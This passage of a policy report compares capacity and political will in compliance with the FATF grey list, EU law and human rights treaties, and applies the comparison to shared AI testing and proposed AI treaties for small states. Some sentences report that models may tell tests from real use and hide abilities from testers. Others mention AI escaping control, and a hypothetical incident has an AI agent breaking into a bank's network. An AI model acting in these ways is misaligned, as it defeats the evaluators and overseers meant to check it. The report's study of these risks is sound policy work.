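Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the FATF's grey list in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Congo is far poorer than Vietnam, which stayed on the list. Vietnam's deadlines all expired in May 2025, and the FATF now expects tangible improvements by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Vietnam has a large and capable civil service, so its slowness probably reflects reluctance more than inability, although its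 plan was also longer than Congo's.

South Sudan is closer to a pure case of inability. More than four years after the FATF listed it in 2021, it had made limited progress and still lacked a fully working financial intelligence unit. But the FATF also asked it for stronger political commitment.

### The price of a listing

The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers in grey-listed countries, and warns against cutting off whole groups of them. But a bank in Ouagadougou that wants to pay a supplier in dollars normally needs an account with a larger bank abroad. The foreign bank may close that account if it decides that the checks cost more than the account earns. Closure hurts importers and families who depend on money from relatives abroad, even though the failings were their government's.

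Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated for the International Monetary Fund that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used bank transactions as well as national statistics and, looking separately at the period around the announcement, found that inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The announcement figure may miss part of the effect, since banks and firms can anticipate a listing and react during the evaluation. Countries also often have other problems when the FATF lists them, which makes any estimate uncertain.

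Removal from the list reversed only 40 to 70 per cent of the fall, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, probably because foreign banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. A government that reforms to win back investors may therefore be disappointed for some time.

Some governments cannot end the penalty on their own. The FATF decided in June 2014 that Syria and Yemen had completed their action plans, but nobody could visit safely to confirm it, and both were still on the list in October 2025.

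In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review. A country with poor results now has priority if it is an FATF member, has a high income or has a financial sector worth more than US$10 billion, twice the earlier threshold. The least developed countries are exempt unless the FATF finds that they pose a significant risk, and those it reviews can get two years to improve before they might be listed. The FATF expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next round of evaluations (FATF, 2024).

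The new gray-list criteria of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) scale the pressure to a country's importance and means, while the 40 Recommendations stay the same for everyone. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, wanted the change to come with higher standards for the financial centres through which much illicit money flows, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). This is reasonable, since a financial centre like London is more useful to money launderers than a city like Bangui.

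In October 2026 the FATF also agreed to tailor its evaluations to low-capacity countries, so that these countries can start with the reforms that matter most. Its president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received the lowest grade, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A finance minister can learn little about where to begin when most of the grades are the lowest possible.

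### Emails to 3,700 company sellers

Evaluators learn about a country mostly from its officials and documents. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman instead approached the firms that are supposed to follow the rules. They studied firms that set up shell companies, which exist on paper and can hide the person who controls a bank account. Under the FATF's standard, these firms should identify their customers. The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries, asking for a company that nobody could trace to the sender.

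The researchers used 21 invented identities, as one of them explained in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). The standard email came from a supposed consultant in a rich country with little corruption. Other versions added a sentence, such as a mention of the international rules or an offer to pay extra for secrecy, or changed the sender, for example to a supposed government purchasing employee in a country known for corruption. The researchers randomly assigned the versions to firms so they could attribute differences in the average reply to the wording.

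Of the firms' replies, 48 per cent did not demand proper identification and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all, according to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. Three of the changes to the email had these effects:

- **An offer to pay extra** made firms less likely to follow the rules.
- **A risk of corruption** led fewer firms to reply, but those that did were also less careful, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, reported with alarm.
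- **A mention of international law** made no significant difference overall.

A later analysis of 1,639 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found an exception to the last result, which was that firms in tax havens did respond when the email referred to international law. These firms were also already the most likely to follow the rules. Getting an untraceable company was about three times as hard in a tax haven as in a rich country, and firms in developing countries also often complied better than those in rich ones.

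This counts against the view that compliance depends mainly on capacity. Asking for a certified copy of a passport takes little skill or money, and firms on small islands did it more often than firms in countries with far larger regulators. Around 2000, international bodies had threatened and blacklisted many tax havens, while rich countries mostly drew up the blacklists. This difference in pressure fits the experiment's results, but the experiment cannot test whether it caused them.

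However, the experiment measured firms directly and governments only indirectly. A firm that ignored the email may have been refusing a suspicious customer or simply busy. The researchers never bought a company, so some firms that asked for nothing at first might have wanted a passport before completing the sale. The results also combine weak enforcement with inadequate laws. A careless firm suggests weak enforcement if the country has a good law, but without one the firm may have broken no law, and the fault lies with the legislators.

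According to the FATF's evaluations, 52 per cent of countries had adequate laws on company ownership in 2022, but only 9 per cent were substantially effective in applying them.

### A register that the United States emptied

The United States is an example of a capable state that lacked the will to act. For years the FATF gave it the lowest grade for its laws on company ownership. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. The FATF raised the grade by two steps in 2024, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

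In March 2025 the Treasury provisionally exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what American owners had already reported, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026). The government had the law, the database and the staff, but decided that the benefit did not justify the burden on business. This was a lack of will, though not necessarily bad faith, and training would not have changed the decision.

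The FATF published its next evaluation of the United States in December 2026. It criticised the gap on company ownership but gave the country good grades on nine of the 11 outcomes, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). American courts had convicted 6,441 people of money laundering in five years. These grades keep the country well clear of the grey list, and it has three years to fix its main weaknesses. Burkina Faso spent more than four years on the list for failings that mattered far less to global money laundering.

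### Capacity and will in larger data sets

Single cases can mislead, so other researchers have compared many states over many years. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) used more than 6,300 violations of EU law to test several explanations together. Powerful members broke the rules more often, as expected if states do so because they can get away with it. Members with inefficient bureaucracies also broke them more often, as expected if states lack the means to comply. Small countries with efficient civil services had the best record, and Italy did much worse than the United Kingdom, which had similar political power but a better bureaucracy.

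This matches the pattern among the EU's AI authorities, where small members such as Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania finished ahead of Germany and France. In a later book, *Why noncompliance* (2021), Börzel added a third factor, political controversy over the EU, and found that violations had declined since 1994.

Mbaye (2010) examined nearly 40 years of EU cases and found that court proceedings can overcome a lack of political will, but that structural difficulties also hold states back. On this evidence, a European Commission lawsuit might well have hurried some of the governments that were late in naming AI authorities.

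The weak point of all this work is the data, because nobody measures violations of EU law directly (Börzel, 2001). Researchers count the cases the Commission pursues, and the count changes when the Commission changes its strategy. They also use power as a stand-in for will, but a large country may break more rules because it has more industries and lobbyists. Even the EU's weakest administrations are strong by world standards, so the results may understate how much capacity matters elsewhere.

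Human rights treaties cover a much wider range of states. Cole (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose protections include freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest. He used a two-stage statistical model, a common way to account for states choosing which treaties to join. Governments with more effective bureaucracies complied better, while other aspects of state capacity mattered less.

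In a further study, *Managing to mitigate abuse*, Cole combined several indicators into one score of bureaucratic capacity for 134 countries from 1984 to 2010. Countries with higher scores had better records on protecting people from physical abuse, whether or not they were democracies. To stop torture, a government needs the capacity to train, pay and discipline the police in every district, as well as the will. If capacity matters for stopping torture, it should matter at least as much for AI commitments, which require governments to supervise private companies.

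These are correlations, and a ruler who wants to respect rights may also build a better civil service. Ratings of bureaucratic quality also often rely on expert opinion, and an expert who knows that a country tortures prisoners may give its officials lower ratings.

Asking which of the two explanations is right may also be the wrong way to put it. Anaya Muñoz and Murdie, in *The Will and the Way*, argue that neither capacity nor willingness is enough alone. A simple way to express this is to multiply them:

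improvement = *b* × *C* × *W*,

where *C* is capacity, *W* is willingness, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is a constant. Raising *C* from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.36*b* if *W* is 0.9, but only 0.04*b* if *W* is 0.1. The same grant for the same office would then do nine times as much good under a willing government, and a study that averaged the two would find a mediocre effect that fits neither.

### An email test for AI contacts

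An AI treaty could copy the FATF's two sets of grades, but it would have trouble copying the pressure that the grey list puts on countries. The grey list works because foreign banks fear fines from their own regulators and avoid risky customers. No comparable group of companies has a reason to avoid a country because it lacks an AI office, and a developer might even prefer such a country.

The shell company experiment would be easier to adapt. With governments' prior consent, a treaty body could email each country's AI contact a report of an invented incident and record how long a useful answer took. OpenAI's real report to Services Australia waited almost 36 hours in an inbox. Naming an authority by decree would not shorten a country's response time unless somebody read the messages.

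With repeated tests, the treaty body could also begin to separate capacity from will. It could choose by lot which contact offices received a grant first, and later which countries' response times it published first, and then compare how much each step sped up responses. The test would cover only the cheapest of the specialist tasks.

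## Shared AI testing and the design of future AI treaties

Most small states will have to rely on others to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. By late 2026 several international bodies were offering them help with AI, but mostly with using it rather than overseeing it.

### Where a small state can turn

The closest thing to a shared laboratory is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its new name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia,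 Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

The members do the network's testing with their own staff. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average institute's budget at US$10 million and its staff at a few dozen people. The network's main products are joint tests and a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators. NAAIMES (2026) expects governments outside the network to need such evaluators too, but a ministry that has nobody to follow the guide will get little use from it.

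Kenya is the only African member, and its part in two joint tests shows what a state without a large laboratory can contribute. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which the institutes gave two models the same risky requests in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, and the other institutes translated requests and judged the replies in languages their staff spoke. On average, 85 per cent of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 74 per cent of the other's. In Kiswahili, the gap between the models reached 31 percentage points in one category of harm. That difference would matter to a Kenyan ministry choosing between the models, and a test in English would not have revealed it.

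The later exercise covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. The contributor lists suggest that about four Kenyans took part in each test. A few people with the right language and local knowledge can therefore do useful work if a partner supplies the software and computers.

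Kenya still has little power to act on what it finds. It has no dedicated AI law and relies on its 2019 data protection act (International Science Council, 2026). The UK is paying for the drafting of a national AI policy, which the committee had hoped to finish by June 2026 (iAfrica, *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy*). In September officials were still validating a draft (The Standard, *Kenya moves towards AI policy*). That month Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic that covers safety and evaluation, but neither side announced money, computing power or a timetable (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*).

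Southeast Asia is building the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which will have its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur and work on training, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). The network has not published any test results so far. Malaysia may provide some of the missing expertise, since in July it announced a national AI safety institute that is supposed to test models (*Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*).

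The United Nations offers governments evidence about AI and may later offer money. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, and that the Secretary-General reported on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. The panel's 40 experts summarise research for every government, which saves small ministries a great deal of reading. They do not test models or advise on whether to buy a particular product.

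At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for a US$3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. Governments may not pay for it. Simon Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that there was "no appetite and even less money" when governments discussed ambitious UN institutions in 2024. A cheaper UN-supported network for AI training opened in Geneva in July 2026, with a Kenyan university among its founders, according to JKUAT (2026).

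China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Ten of the 29 countries are African, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

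WAICO's agreement mentions safe and fair AI, but the organization's main functions are common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). None of these is model testing. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping separately offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. Spread evenly over 130 countries, that would be fewer than 40 places each.

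| Source of help | Members | Money and staff | Output or task | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | Members' own, on average US$10 million and a few dozen people | Joint tests, guide for evaluators | Oversight |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | ASEAN states | No public figures | Secretariat, planned training | Oversight |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No budget for national offices | Summaries of research | Both |
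| Proposed UN fund | Open to developing countries | US$3 billion sought | None yet | Use |
| WAICO | 29 founders, at least five later signatories | No public figures | Standards, open-source support | Use |

Help with using AI and help with overseeing it overlap a little, because an engineer who learns to build a medical chatbot can also learn to test one. But the engineer will test it only if somebody pays for the testing. Brazil's national AI plan is worth about US$4.25 billion, and less than 0.5 per cent of that goes to oversight, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in ten years.

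Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the shortage is of money rather than experts, who appear where somebody requires and funds audits. They want development banks and foundations to make an independent evaluation a condition of each AI grant. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would profit from the rule. The idea is still practical, because a donor already has to approve the project and can withhold the money, which gives it some of the power that a poor country's regulator lacks. The rule could leave a clinic in Malawi waiting for an auditor when a clinic in Munich would not have to, so the donor should pay for the audit on top of the grant.

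### Borrowing a test result

Reliance, or using another institution's test results, is the cheapest way to judge a model. Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot that advises pregnant women in Kiswahili. An official could look up what UK AISI or another institute has published about the underlying model, such as whether it helps with cyberattacks or how easily users can get around its safeguards. The results are free and come from a laboratory the ministry could never afford, but several things limit what the official can conclude from them.

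The first difficulty is access, because outside evaluators can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The EU's AI Office can demand access under European law, but not on behalf of Kenya's health ministry. Vij and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing two models that anyone could download. A state that relies on published tests therefore knows least about the newest closed models, which may be the most dangerous.

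The results also go out of date. The two models in the multilingual exercise came out in 2024, but the report appeared in January 2026, when many users had already moved on to newer models. A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing its name. An official should check which version the institute tested and ask the supplier in writing whether the product uses that version.

Most published tests also examine a model by itself, whereas people use applications that companies build on models, as Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out. The pregnancy chatbot may add a database of medical advice, a translation step and its own instructions, any of which could introduce errors that the model alone would not make.

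Local uses of AI can go wrong in ways that no one would test for in a frontier model. Eticas audited a Latin American government's system that had scored 3.9 million children to predict which were at risk. The auditors found that the system mostly detected poverty and often scored children whose data had not been used to train it. The government received the report in March 2020 and has never released it, so a neighbouring government buying a similar system could not learn from it.

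Even a good test supports only a limited conclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites UK AISI's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. It also reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that can is not necessarily dangerous. But models can now sometimes tell a test from real use, according to the international safety report that The Standard describes. A model might therefore hide an ability from its testers, which weakens the first part of Righetti's argument.

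As with modified seeds, the ministry can accept foreign findings on general dangers and test local questions itself. Two nurses could write 300 questions in Kiswahili and check the answers. If none of *n* answers is dangerous, a common statistical rule puts the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence, below about

3 / *n*.

For 300 questions that is 1 per cent. The rule holds only if the 300 questions resemble what women ask, which local nurses can judge better than staff at a laboratory in London. Whether 1 per cent is acceptable depends on how many women will use the chatbot and whether a nurse reads the answers first. In a paper summarised by UK AISI, France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to work out first which decision the test will inform, then begin with a light test.

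### What treaty proposals ask of governments

Shared test results will not stop a company from training a dangerous model, so several researchers have proposed treaties that would. Most of these proposals start with training compute, the number of calculations that chips perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities.

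Proposed thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A low threshold covers far more countries. It also has to fall as training becomes more efficient, so a small state could take on duties without building anything new.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, makes the heaviest demands on national administrations. It would stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. Governments would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their surroundings, and license models above a certain size. Each country would need a regulator independent enough from politicians to halt a training run, revoke a licence or dissolve a company. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and be able to cut off their service.

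The plan relies on an independent regulator, which many states have failed to build. Even Poland placed its AI authority's staff under a ministry. Independence is harder still in one-party states, where officials may overrule a regulator to favour a prized local company. Outside verification might make up for some of the missing independence. China's nuclear regulators sit within the state hierarchy, for example, but IAEA inspectors visit some of the country's civilian nuclear sites. Outside inspectors could also partly make up for a lack of staff at a small state's regulator.

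In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would move more of the technical work to an international body. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept at a declared site open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so a university in a poor country could easily own enough chips to fall under this rule.

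A weak administration can find chips much more easily than it can test models. Importers bring chips in through customs, as they did with CFCs, and international monitors could check what the chips are being used for. The ban on dangerous research would be harder to enforce because investigators would have to understand the research, though a country with few AI researchers would have few people to watch. The larger objection is political: MIRI's researchers concede that the will for such an agreement does not exist, and Ghana's government might resent limits on its university set by the United States and China. Defenders can answer that existing AI applications would remain available, and that small countries would also be harmed if a superintelligence escaped control.

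Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder approach, in which developers could continue to develop models above a compute threshold only if their models, information security and management were audited. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. National governments would have to give these decisions legal force at home. This form of pooling suits a state without experts, which would need the power to enforce a pause but not the skill to decide on one.

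The existing network is very different from the proposed one. NAAIMES compares methods and has no power to pause anything, and it has just removed "safety" from its name. Nearly all its members are rich countries. A treaty could add members and powers, but a country such as Ghana or Moldova would reasonably want a vote before accepting a pause order from ten governments it did not choose. The proposal also depends on tests that cannot certify safety. Its supporters can reply that auditors don't need certainty to stop a model that has clearly shown a dangerous ability, and that an audit of security or management looks for failings that are easier to see.

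### The fear of being shut out

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organization certify whole jurisdictions by checking whether each state's regulation of civilian AI met common standards. Outside bodies already assess states in a similar way on aviation, shipping and money laundering. Certified states could refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling specialised chips to those jurisdictions. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the standards, supervise its developers and pass the assessment.

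Poor states might fail the assessment for lack of staff and then lose trade. The import ban would do little harm to a Kenyan exporter that uses an American model if the United States was certified, because the AI would come from a certified jurisdiction. But it would hurt a Ghanaian company that had adapted its own model to give crop advice and wanted to sell it abroad. The chip ban would be worse, since it could stop Ghana from equipping its planned computing centre. Certification would penalise poor states mainly for trying to build AI, and they would find this hard to distinguish from protectionism.

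The treaty body could certify states without a large data centre under lighter requirements, like those the IAEA now offers states with little uranium. It could also send experts to a struggling state before anyone imposed a penalty. The FATF has already taken a similar step by exempting most of the least developed countries from its reviews.

This would remove much of the danger, but a company might then put its data centre in whichever certified state supervised it least, much as shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules. The assessors would have to look most closely at states that had recently attracted a large centre. Certification would also need China's participation. Otherwise, states that failed could turn to Chinese suppliers, and WAICO already gives many of them a place to negotiate. The threat would then have little effect, and honest governments would doubt that certification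 had been worth the money they spent on it.

### A hypothetical state with one data centre

The state, treaty and figures in this example are hypothetical. The state has three million people, a communications regulator, a small data protection office and a cyber emergency team that works around the clock. None of these bodies employs an AI specialist. In January 2027 a foreign cloud company applies to build a data centre that will hold 10,000 advanced chips and open in January 2028. The state has joined a treaty that requires an outside audit of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and gives members access to a shared pool of experts.

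The government first needs to know whether the centre could train such a model. If *F* is the threshold, *n* the number of chips and *r* the useful calculations each chip performs per second, then

training time = *F* / (*n* × *r*).

With *r* at 4 × 10¹⁴, a run would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach the threshold. The centre clearly falls under the treaty. At a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run would take about three days, and at 10²¹, about four minutes. An inspector who came once a year could easily miss a 29-day run, so the state needs continuous records as well as visits.

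| Task | Arrangement | Own staff | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an authority | Does it itself, inside the communications regulator | 1 head | February 2027 |
| Receive incident reports | Does it itself by day, with the cyber team on duty at night | 2 contact officers | April 2027 |
| Pass a law | Does it itself, using a model law from abroad | 1 lawyer | December 2027 |
| Inspect the centre | Delegates to an auditor that the pool chooses and the owner pays | 2 engineers | First visit December 2027 |
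| Assess models | Relies on foreign tests and shares local-language tests with neighbours | 2 testers | From January 2028 |
| Sanction | Does it itself | The same lawyer | From January 2028 |
| Report to the treaty body | Does it itself | The same head | January 2029 |

The office's eight staff cost US$320,000 a year at US$40,000 each, and another US$180,000 might cover travel, equipment and extra days of expert help. The total, US$500,000, is a twentieth of the average safety institute's budget. If the chips cost US$300 million, a yearly levy of 0.2 per cent of their cost would raise US$600,000, enough to fund the office. The levy should go to the treasury first, because an office that collects its whole income from one company will hesitate to shut that company down.

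Parliament may well pass the law late, so the government should not wait for it. The government will have the most power over the company in January 2027, before it grants the building permit and the grid connection. It can make both conditional on a register of large customers, records of how they use the chips, and access for inspectors. These conditions will still apply if Parliament does not pass the law until 2029.

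The two contact officers cannot keep watch day and night on their own, because covering one post around the clock takes about five people once holidays and illness are counted. The cyber emergency team is already staffed overnight, so it could cover the watch with only written instructions on how to recognize an AI incident and whom to call.

Outside experts matter most for inspection. The grid operator can report how much electricity the centre uses, which shows that the chips are busy but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. The pool's auditor would compare the power records with the customer register and a sample of computer logs. The state's two engineers would accompany the auditor and read the report. They need to understand it well enough to notice if a large customer is missing, but they don't need to be able to carry out the audit themselves. If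 the pool is slow to start, the government could pay a foreign institute for perhaps 20 days of inspection a year.

When a customer plans to cross the threshold, the state asks the pool to audit the model. The developer may be in another country and refuse to hand over the model, but it needs the chips, which the permit lets the government withhold. Few small states have this much power over a frontier developer. The two testers would spend their time on AI systems that citizens use, working with colleagues in a neighbouring country that shares the language.

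Suppose that in March 2028 a bank abroad reports that an AI agent running in the centre has broken into its network. The night officer calls the centre, the cyber team secures the logs, and the pool's experts begin working out what happened. Somebody must also order the company to cut off the customer, which no foreign expert has the legal power to do. The company may warn the prime minister that it will build its next centre elsewhere. The law should therefore let the head of the AI office suspend a customer for 72 hours without asking a minister. That gives the pool enough time to send its first findings.
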